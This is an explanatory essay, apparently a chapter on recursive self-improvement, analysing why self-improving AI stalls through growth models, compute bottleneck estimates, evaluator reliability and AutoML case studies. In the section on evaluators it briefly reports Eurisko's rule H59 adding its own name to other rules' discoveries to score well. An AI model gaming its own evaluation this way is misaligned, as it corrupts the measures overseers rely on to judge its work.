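The paper combines the first three into a single number, R = χa/σ. Small improvements amplify one another when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in capability could make research 3 per cent more productive, but developers lose half of that gain during development, and the rise also makes progress 1 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 1 = 1.5. If the developers lost only a fifth of the gain, R would be 2.4. Hiring more people would speed up progress but leave R unchanged. If AI supplies all the effort, with no loss and no delay, then a equals λ and σ equals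 β, so R equals r.

Delay limits the speed of an explosion. With R = 1.5, each trip round the loop multiplies the effect of a small improvement by at most 1.5. If a trip takes six months, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much research the developers do in that time.

Rising hardness can also end an explosion. The paper models a research approach with a limit, X, in which σ rises without bound as capability approaches X. In its main example, capability, x, starts at 0, X is 1 and σ is 2 / (1 − x). If the realised gain, χa, stays at 5, R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when x reaches 0.6 and is 0.5 at 0.8. The system therefore speeds up until x is 0.6 and then slows down. A new approach could move the limit, so research could continue after one approach runs out.

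The model also applies to Hanson's point that insights come from large communities. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, so improvements within each one fade. If they learn from each other with a strength of 0.4, the combined R is 1.1, and improvements grow across the pair. A test on an isolated program could therefore miss feedback that exists across a field.

The paper presents its scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. It is useful here mainly because it separates two kinds of failure that look the same from outside. Progress can fade because problems have become hard, or because the system's discoveries do little to help it make more.

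### Would a machine face the same difficulty?

The historical data describe human researchers, who must master a growing stock of knowledge before they can add to it. Machines are much better at storing and retrieving knowledge, so part of the decline may not apply to them. Thorstad accepts this but argues that the main cause is the problems themselves, because any sensible researcher, human or machine, makes the easy discoveries first. The 18-fold figure for chips does not separate the two causes, so we cannot tell how much of the decline would apply to machines.

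Yudkowsky gave evolution as an example of a search that did not slow down. He argued that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to brains for hundreds of millions of years, without any insight into how they worked. If better brains had become much harder to find, later steps should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

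Hanson thought that people overtook chimpanzees mainly by accumulating insights through culture. If so, the last changes to the brain may have been modest, and much of the later progress came from a growing number of people sharing what they knew. Evolution would then be weaker evidence that brain design has constant returns. It would better support the view that extra effort can outweigh diminishing returns.

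Yudkowsky also argued that past trends leave out a feedback loop. If you own a bond that pays $10 a year and spend the interest, you have received $30 after three years. If you buy more bonds with the interest, your income grows exponentially. Likewise, he argued, a machine that puts its gains back into research should not follow the trend set by people who could not. He is right that reinvestment matters, and setting S = A in the growth equation accounts for it, but it does not guarantee acceleration. If β = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, even though the AI puts every gain back into research.

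### How well this explains Eurisko's stall

The fishing analogy fits the fleet game best. The game had fixed rules and a limited number of loopholes, and Eurisko's agenda shrank within days as the program used up its ideas. The analogy also fits Eurisko's work in mathematics, where people had already made most of the easy discoveries.

The timing of the stall is harder to explain. Chip researchers' productivity halved about every ten years, but they kept chip density growing by adding people. Eurisko ran into trouble after hundreds or thousands of hours of computing. The growth equation only ever predicts that progress will slow, so an early halt would need a nearby limit like X.

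AM stalled because its definitions had grown too long for it to edit well. It still had plenty of useful ideas to find, since mathematicians had gone far beyond prime numbers and unique factorisation. Likewise, when Lenat and his colleagues shortened the code of Eurisko's heuristics, they made the underlying ideas easier for that program to reach, but no simpler. A defender could count this kind of difficulty as frontier hardness too, since σ measures how difficult progress is for a given system, but frontier hardness would then no longer be a difficulty that every searcher faces.

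Weak feedback may have limited Eurisko more than the difficulty of finding improvements did. Only 18 of its 200 interesting discoveries in mathematics were heuristics or kinds of slot. The rest did much less to improve its search, so even a mild rise in difficulty could have kept R below 1.

Success also did not bring Eurisko more research effort. Its fleets won two national tournaments, but its next search ran no faster. In the growth equation with β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before when AI supplies the effort, but 1.41 times as long when the effort stays fixed.

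## The case that search and testing were the limit

Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the fleet game, enough time for between 2,600 and 39,000 simulated battles if it did nothing else. A single ship had about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. There may have been far better fleets that were no harder to describe than the ones Eurisko found, but it would have tested almost none of them.

On this view, a program stalls because it cannot run the trials it needs. There may be too many candidates, each test may take too much compute, or the evaluator may accept changes that are not real gains. Extra compute helps with the first two problems, but if the evaluator is bad, it may only make false gains accumulate faster.

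### Too many candidates

Suppose a program writes its changes in a language of ten symbols. There are 1,000 possible changes of length three, and adding three more symbols multiplies that number by 1,000. At one test a second, testing every possible change takes about 17 minutes for length three, 12 days for length six and 32 years for length nine.

Faster computers extend such a search slowly, because each additional symbol requires ten times as much compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year and that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, so total compute grows 3.75-fold a year. A program that received that whole increase could search changes one symbol longer every 21 months, which is only linear growth in length from exponential growth in compute.

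Counting candidates can exaggerate the problem, though, because there may also be more useful changes at longer lengths. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible changes by ten and the number of useful ones by five, the share that is useful halves with each symbol. A program that samples at random then needs eight times as many trials to find a useful change of length six as to find one of length three. It would need 1,000 times as many only if the number of useful changes stayed the same.

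Partial success helps even more, as Friedberg found when he split a problem into parts. If the first half of a six-symbol change already raises the score, the program needs at most 2,000 trials to find the whole change.

A toy model on the UBC Wiki takes this idea to its extreme. Each program in the model generates new programs at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and a new program takes over if it is expected to reach the goal in fewer steps. In simulations, the search time grew only with the logarithm of the size of the space, so a space 1,000 times larger added a fixed number of steps. But nobody could calculate the expected number of steps for a real problem without already knowing a great deal about where the answer lies.

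Every efficient search depends on knowledge of this kind. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that a universal search through possible minds is infeasible because we have no information for narrowing it down. The theorems are true, but we rarely face a problem drawn evenly from all possible ones, and heuristics give us information about the problems we do face.

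#### Why representation and search cannot be judged apart

Suppose the useful six-symbol change consists of two blocks of three symbols. If a programmer gives each block a name, the language has twelve symbols and the change is only two symbols long. The program now has 144 candidates to try instead of a million. Adding the two names shortens the search as much as using a computer almost 7,000 times faster. If computer speed doubled every two years, that speedup would take about 26 years.

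Badly chosen names make the search harder. If the programmer adds 90 names that never help, the language has 100 symbols, and even a three-symbol change is one of a million possibilities.

When the original program stalls, an observer can blame either the designer for leaving out two names or the computer for being 7,000 times too slow. Both explanations are right, since fixing either problem would lead to the same discovery. The amount of searching needed depends on the representation, so a poor representation does less harm on a machine that can search more.

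The two remedies still differ in difficulty. In 1980 nobody could buy a computer 7,000 times faster, whereas anyone who knows which two blocks to name can do it in a minute. Lenat and his colleagues shortened Eurisko's heuristics without a faster computer, but they took six years to work out how.

### Tests that cost too much

A laboratory that develops AI needs ideas and it needs compute to try them out. Economists describe the combination with this production function:

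Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is human or machine research labour, and the parameter a sets the relative weight of K and L. The exponent ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research output.

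Suppose a is 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1. The table shows research output when AI multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

The ceilings arise because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves only the compute term, so Y approaches a^(1/ρ) × K. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2K when ρ is −1 and 16K when ρ is −0.25.

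These limits cap the speed of research but not what it can eventually achieve. A laboratory that doubles its speed and then gets no faster still keeps making discoveries. Scarce compute can therefore prevent an acceleration, but it can explain a stall only if tests also keep needing more compute or the share of tested ideas that work keeps falling.

#### Estimates that point both ways

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the growth equation from the previous section, with research effort S equal to Y. They assumed that AI can do all the labour and that hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, which is the same as r being above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − a), or 2 when a is 0.5. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling and an explosion requires a negative β,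 meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, since a fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by raising compute per researcher more than proportionally, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

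Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

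The two results depend on what counts as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute one full-size test would take. If small tests stop being informative as models grow, researchers have to run large ones.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI put 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute, not a third of it. A constant error would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption also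 keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could badly distort their second estimate.

Even the first estimate is uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. With a = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 325 times the original speed, which is high enough that a laboratory might not notice it for a long time.

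Another problem with applying either number to automated research is that the data come from years when compute per researcher was rising. Millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers would sharply lower that ratio, to a level at which no laboratory has ever operated.

#### Ideas that need large tests

Some ideas show their full value only in large models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. All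 of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that they could reconstruct.

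They extrapolated a long way from their largest model, which had only 29 million parameters, and the total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Ho and colleagues had also looked for algorithms whose advantage keeps growing with scale and found the effect negligible. But they fitted equations to published results from many different models, and such data make it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger budgets. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its exact size.

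If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the software efficiency A in the growth equation depends on which model is used as the baseline. They calculate that the same series of modern models improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the models' only steady advantage came from using more computing power over time. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would not get that kind of progress.

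Small tests can also point to the wrong answer. Before Chinchilla, developers had a rule that favoured larger models and less data, which an earlier team had derived partly from models that were too small. That rule and Chinchilla's performed about equally well at the sizes the earlier team tested, but the old rule did worse at larger sizes. By 2023 it would have wasted nearly three-quarters of a training budget. The Transformer is a less worrying case because it already clearly beat the LSTM in tiny models. A small test would have picked the right design but understated its value.

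Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in choosing a new architecture. This could produce a spurt of progress that ends once the parts of research AI cannot speed up use most of the resources.

Some tests take time that more compute can't shorten. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed argues that the data for many research skills don't exist yet. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect recording to take months before training could begin, and he would expect the first attempt to fail. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, is more optimistic. Teenagers learn to drive in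 about 20 hours, so he thinks a much more efficient way of learning from limited data must exist and that AI researchers would probably find it quickly. The driving example shows that fewer trials can be enough, but not how many trials it would take to discover such a method.

### Evaluators that accept false gains

A program that tests many bad ideas needs a very accurate evaluator. Suppose the evaluator accepts every useful change and mistakenly accepts 1 per cent of the useless ones. At Eurisko's hit rate in mathematics, one in five, 96 per cent of the accepted changes would be real gains. At its hit rate in chip design, one in 500, only 17 per cent would be. At the chip design rate, if a false gain did half as much harm as a real one did good, the program would get worse with nearly every batch of changes it accepted.

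Repeating the test solves this with little extra testing if the mistakes are random. If one in 500 of 100,000 candidates is a real gain, the evaluator accepts 200 real gains and 998 false ones. A second, independent test of those 1,198 leaves about ten false ones, so 95 per cent of what remains is real. Repetition doesn't help when the test makes the same mistake every time. Eurisko's rule H59, which added its own name to other rules' discoveries, would have scored just as well on every repetition.

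This is why the independence of the evaluator matters as much as its accuracy. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. They found that demonstrated self-improvement was strongest where the evaluators were most reliable. They cite earlier work showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation, revision by a model improved fluency and style much more than faithfulness to the original, and it made the text more like the model's usual writing.

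The ranking comes from a survey of published systems, which differ in their tasks as well as their evaluators. Mathematics and programming may suit language models for reasons other than being easy to check. But the pattern matches what developers do, since almost every new system in the survey for revising a model's output relies on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

Models can also generate their own training data for tasks whose answers can be checked. According to Transformer, a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only the ones whose answers check out. Decisions about how to run a company over several decades can't be checked as quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that building them depends on scarce human experts and that rushing the work produces "slop".

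### Bounds on closed loops

Several writers have tried to prove that a system cannot improve itself far without outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation of recursive self-improvement in which no outside test selects the better agents and the agents get no outside information about how to improve. These conditions exclude every program in this history, since even Eurisko learned from simulated battles and had Lenat to correct it.

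Yampolskiy describes the formal version that Mahoney later worked out. A self-improving program is the first in an endless sequence in which each program writes the next, and each does better than the last on a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program, meaning the length of the shortest program that would produce it, grows no faster than log n. To recreate the millionth program, you need only the first program, an instruction to run the sequence, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, so a million rounds of self-improvement add almost no complexity.

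The proof assumes a closed system, and its measure ignores running time. A comment on the forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a program could replace itself with a faster one that draws the same conclusions, which most people would call an improvement. When a chess program learns by playing against itself, everything it learns, apart from random numbers, follows from the rules and the training code, so by this measure the champion is hardly more complex than the beginner. Yet working out what follows from the rules and code can take years of computing.

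Yampolskiy argues that a program cannot rewrite itself into one that solves a problem the original could not, because the rewriting was part of what the original did, so the original could solve the problem after all. The argument works only if "cannot solve" means never, even with unlimited time, without new information. Otherwise, the same reasoning would show that no student could learn to solve an equation, since the learning would be part of what the student could already do.

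He also doubts that a system could test intelligence above its own level. This is a serious difficulty where judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it. It matters less where checking is easier, since a weak chess player can see who has won. Another of his concerns is that small errors that escape every test may build up over many generations, whether or not the loop is closed. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of adding a serious error, the chance of at least one after 100 generations is 63 per cent.

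A language model forms a closed loop when it trains its successor on its own output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that nothing in this loop pushes the successor to improve. The training rewards the successor for matching the distribution of its predecessor's text, so an exact copy of the predecessor would score best.

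In practice the copy gets worse because each generation learns from a limited sample, so rare outputs disappear by chance and nothing in the loop restores them. In their simplified model, each generation that learns from N items loses, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity. With N = 100, about 37 per cent remains after 100 generations and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

A surprisingly small amount of outside data can keep the model accurate. Suppose outside data make up a half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. The share shrinks towards zero, but the model's original error shrinks too, and after 99 rounds only 1 per cent of it is left. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, they shrink too fast and half of the original error remains forever. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the total amount of correction matters, rather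 than the share in any one round. (This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which requires the samples to grow as well.)

A theorem called the data-processing inequality also shows that processing data cannot create information about the world that the data did not contain. But a system with limited compute seldom uses all the information it has. Imagine 1,024 closed boxes, one of which, chosen at random, holds a coin. The contents of the boxes determine the coin's position, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened half of the boxes has gained 5.5 bits on average, and can gain the rest by opening more without violating the theorem. A closed loop can likewise keep discovering consequences of what it already has, but it has to search for them.

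None of these results limits a system that can run experiments. A proof checker can reject a false proof even if the model assigns it high confidence, and timing a rewritten program can show that it runs no faster. Such tests correct the system from outside the model, even when people contribute no data. Zenil and colleagues themselves distinguish a system that works without people from one that no longer has any independent test.

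Those who see search and testing as the limit think open-ended research is harder, because the system has to decide what to measure and build new tests as it goes. A fixed measure, such as winning at chess, stays valid however strong the player becomes, but it covers only chess. An AI that improved its own evaluator would need a way to check the new one without relying on the one it was replacing. The theorems do not show that this is impossible. Scientists do it whenever they check a new instrument against an older one and against predictions that could fail.

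### Telling the explanations apart

The arguments that compute is scarce and that people are indispensable can use the same production function. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that compute is unlimited but that some share of research tasks still needs people. When σ is below 1, research can then run at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times as fast as people working alone, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 4 times if AI can do half the tasks, 100 times if it can do 90 per cent and 10,000 times if it can do 99 per cent. If a laboratory stopped accelerating, its output alone would not be enough to tell whether the limit was compute or people.

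When tests become more expensive, it is just as easy to conclude wrongly that ideas have become harder to find. If each new improvement needs an experiment ten times larger than the last, a laboratory will get fewer improvements for its money. An economist who looks only at total spending and improvements will record falling research productivity, even if the ideas are no harder to think of than before.

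The explanations make different predictions about individual trials, so a record of every candidate, the resources it used and its later performance would help distinguish between these explanations.

| Cause of the stall | What happens to the trials | Likely effect of 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Too many candidates | Each trial is cheap, but useful changes become rare | Progress resumes and then slows again |
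| Expensive tests | The hit rate holds steady while the cost per trial rises | Progress resumes until tests outgrow the new budget |
| Unreliable evaluator | The program accepts many changes, but few pass an independent test | Mostly more false gains |
| Poor design by people | The hit rate recovers when someone changes the representation | Little, unless the search can make up for the design |
| Harder improvements | The hit rate falls for every searcher, whatever its representation | A burst that fades |

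The rows for too many candidates and harder improvements look alike until somebody changes the representation. If a new vocabulary restores the hit rate on the same computer, the old difficulty came from the program, not the subject, as was probably the case with AM. This test cannot fully separate search from design, because adding the two missing names helped as much as a computer 7,000 times faster would have.

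For present-day laboratories, the most useful unknown to measure is σ. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents as the labour, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

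A survey about the effect of doubling labour would probably settle little. With a = 0.5, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.46 if it is 2. No manager can estimate progress finely enough to tell these apart, even though adding labour can never more than double output if σ is 0.5 and can raise it without limit if σ is 1 or 2. With 100 times the labour, the factors are about 2, 10 and 30. Nobody can hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but a laboratory could run 100 times as many AI agents on the same research problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

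## How much of automated machine learning's success was built in by people?

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses programs to choose a model's layout, settings or training rule. It allows a better test of the designer explanation than Eurisko did, because researchers can keep the search space that people designed and replace the search method with random choice. Random choice should do almost as well if the gains came from the space, but much worse if they came from the search.

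### Searching for a network's layout

Neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that looks for the layout of a neural network, became a mainstream subject after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to design a network that rivalled the best hand-made ones. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The search ran in a loop:

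1. A controller, itself a small neural network, writes out a new design one choice at a time. For each layer it chooses the height and width of the filters (small patterns that the layer matches against the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their number from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chooses which earlier layers to connect to this one.
2. The program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 images, going through them 50 times.
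3. It measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 images and cubes it to get a reward. Cubing exaggerates the differences between good networks: accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent give rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.
4. It adjusts the controller to make the choices behind a high reward more likely next time.

Step 4 adjusts the controller's parameters in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log P, where R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and ∇ log P is the direction of adjustment that makes the design more probable. Designs become more likely if they score above that average and less likely if they score below it.

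Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, puts the effort at three to four weeks, or about 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The controller's proposals improved during that time, but people had fixed its size and learning rule.

Much of the improvement also came from changes people made between searches. The simplest search produced a design with an error rate of 5.50 per cent. Zoph and Le then let the controller also choose how far each filter moves at a time, but searching this larger space produced a worse design, with an error rate of 6.01 per cent. They reduced the error to 4.47 per cent by adding two layers that shrink the image, at positions they picked themselves, and by making each layer the controller chose stand for a block of three.

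Finally, the researchers added 40 filters to every layer of the finished design, which made the network five times larger and cut its error to 3.65 per cent. The best comparable hand-designed network had an error of 3.74 per cent, and a variant with an extra technique had 3.46 per cent. Without the added filters, the automated design would have had a higher error than both.

The search itself contributed more on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text used to train models to predict the next word. Zoph and Le's best design had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous best. The controller's designs were also clearly better than designs chosen at random from the same space. But the space still drew on earlier human work. Every design included the separate memory value of the LSTM, a network people invented in the 1990s, and the best design resembled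 an LSTM in its first few steps.

### Random choice in the same space

Over the next two years, researchers cut the computation needed for a search by a factor of thousands. They searched for a small block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it in a preset pattern. They also replaced separate training of every candidate with weight sharing, in which a program trains one large network containing all the candidates and tests each candidate using only its part of the network. A method called DARTS extended this approach by mixing all the possible operations at each point in the network, adjusting their proportions during training and keeping the operation with the largest share.

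In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested whether these methods beat random search. Earlier comparisons had included few random designs. ENAS, another weight-sharing method, had been compared with only one, and DARTS with 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, within the same space of designs, and tried two versions. One trained hundreds of random designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the process. The other used weight sharing with randomly chosen designs.

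| Search on CIFAR-10 | What chose the designs | GPU-days | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, with the filters they added | Trained controller | about 20,000 | 3.65 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent | 10 | 2.78 |
| Earlier random baseline, 24 designs | Chance | 4 | 3.29 |
| Random with early stopping, over 700 designs | Chance | 9 | 3.03 |
| Random with weight sharing | Chance | 9.7 | 2.85 |

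The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the gap between DARTS and the better random search comes to seven images. Retraining the same design from a different random start changes the result by about as much. Five more runs of the random search were slightly worse and brought its average error to 2.92 per cent, so DARTS probably kept a small advantage.

By 2019, random search using nine GPU-days found a better network than Zoph and Le's trained controller had found using about 20,000. Since random search is not a cleverer way of choosing networks, the improvement came from the cell-based search space, better training techniques and tests that needed less computation, all of which people had devised.

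On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, with DARTS in between at 55.9. A hand-designed network beat them all with 54.4.

Random search also needed human tuning. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the number of training passes, the size of the shared network and the number of designs tested, and the average error in their intermediate tests fell from 3.45 to 3.03 per cent. They also found that short tests can be misleading. Of the winning designs from four DARTS runs, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. None of twelve recent papers on new search methods had published enough for others to reproduce its results exactly.

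Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting how much more computing random search would need to match a new method. If random search needs 1,000 trials to find a design as good as one the new method finds in 500, the new method helps as much as doubling the computer's speed. This comparison measures the search method's contribution separately from that of the search space.

Two benchmarks cannot settle the question for all of AutoML, and the controller did beat chance in Zoph and Le's own search space. But *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites several other studies in which the range of designs the search space allowed mattered at least as much as the search method. Even a well-made space limits what a search can find. The CIFAR-10 cells consisted of a few kinds of filter and pooling layer, so no search among them could have produced a Transformer.

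### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried to do without a search space full of good designs. It started from empty programs and built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, changing programs at random and periodically selecting the ones that performed best on a set of tasks. This search resembled Friedberg's machine of the 1950s but got much further, finding neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind most of modern machine learning.

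The tasks favoured neural networks, because the correct answers came from other neural networks with random weights. The researchers then reduced this bias by using photographs from CIFAR-10 and allowing more operations. They also started some runs from an existing algorithm, which evolution adapted to the task. When the task called for protection against memorising the data, evolution produced something like dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. When the task required fast learning, evolution made the learning steps shrink over time.

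People had already invented all of the techniques that AutoML-Zero found, and they still chose its operations, tasks and selection rule. The result shows that a search can find major ideas in machine learning without a human template. However, AutoML-Zero replaced some of the designers' work with a much longer search, and Jeong and colleagues call the amount of computing this takes prohibitive.

### Learned and discovered optimisers

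An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. It is a promising target for self-improvement because a better optimiser could help train the next system. Most optimisers, including the widely used Adam, are formulas that people wrote. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with a neural network that had learned to change the weights by training on many kinds of training problem.

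VeLO's developers reported that it needed no tuning and usually beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, even when NAdamW had a thousand tuning trials on each problem. On more than 14 per cent of tasks, VeLO was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. The developers ran these comparisons on benchmark problems they had put together themselves. People had also designed the network inside VeLO and chosen its practice problems and its goal, which was to reduce the error on the training data.

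*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an analysis of the claims made about VeLO, puts VeLO's training at 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). It also points out that VeLO does need one setting, the number of training steps, which users have to give it beforehand.

A self-improving system would have to save as much computing as was used to develop it. If VeLO made every training run four times faster, it would save three-quarters of the computing, so users would reach that point after applying it to runs that would otherwise have taken 5,333 TPU-months in total. If it made runs only 10 per cent shorter, they would have to apply it to 40,000 TPU-months of ordinary training.

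In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a formula instead. The result, Lion, keeps a running average of recent gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. It uses only the sign of each average, so it moves every weight up or down by the same amount. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, notes that a short rule like this is easier to analyse and implement than a large learned optimiser.

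Lion cut the computing needed to train image classifiers on one large dataset by a factor of up to five, and to train image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models, its results were similar to Adam's or better, and its developers also found cases where the improvement was small or statistically insignificant. But Google, where most of them worked, put Lion to use in the system that predicts which search ads people will click on.

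As with VeLO, people chose the space of formulas and the tasks for testing them. *Navigating LLM Valley* warns that a rule found on small models may not work for training large language models unless the small tasks reproduce the features that matter at full scale.

### Language models that draw up the space

Language models can write the code for a new network, so people do not need to give them a list of options. Jeong and colleagues used this ability to automate the design of the search space in a system called AgentNAS. A language model first proposes and tests up to 160 networks for a task. It then divides the best one into as many as 20 replaceable parts and writes up to eight versions of each. Finally, a conventional search tries up to 160 combinations of these versions.

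AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks. The language model's own designs beat it on 10 tasks before the final search, which improved on those designs in most cases. On one image task, the error fell from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent. On seven of the tasks, Jeong and colleagues gave the model no information about the subject of the data, and it identified the subject in only one case, so it did not simply recall a published solution for each task. But the results for most tasks come from a single run.

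This is evidence that a capable machine can take over work that designers did. Five language models could all design good starting networks, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable search space. People still decided how the search was set up, though. When Jeong and colleagues tried making every operation replaceable, the space grew to as many as 10⁹⁰ designs, so they told the system to divide networks into larger blocks.

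The final search helped because the language model's own proposals stopped improving early. Another system shows a similar weakness in a version of the random-search check. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), a program improves a network by swapping one component at a time. The researchers varied who decides where to swap and which component to use:

| Where to swap | Which component to use | Accuracy after 100 designs (%) |
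|---|---|---|
| Language model decides | Language model picks from eight | 29.98 |
| Language model picks from five | Language model picks from eight | 30.14 |
| Chance | Language model picks from eight | 34.34 |
| Chance | Chance | 35.58 |

Random choice won by more than five points, and most of that gain came from choosing the position at random. A larger language model did no better. The random version still relied on the language model to set the new component's details. The researchers found that a search tends to stagnate when it relies too heavily on the model's prior knowledge. Even a language model that knows a lot about good networks can choose the next change poorly if it keeps returning to the same few ideas.

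### ASI-Arch

The most ambitious claims for this approach came in July 2025 with ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed new architectures, wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Its developers called the work an "AlphaGo moment" and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery. Sceptics replied that the winning designs might have scored well by luck. A revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), drops the AlphaGo comparison from the title and gives enough detail to check some of these points.

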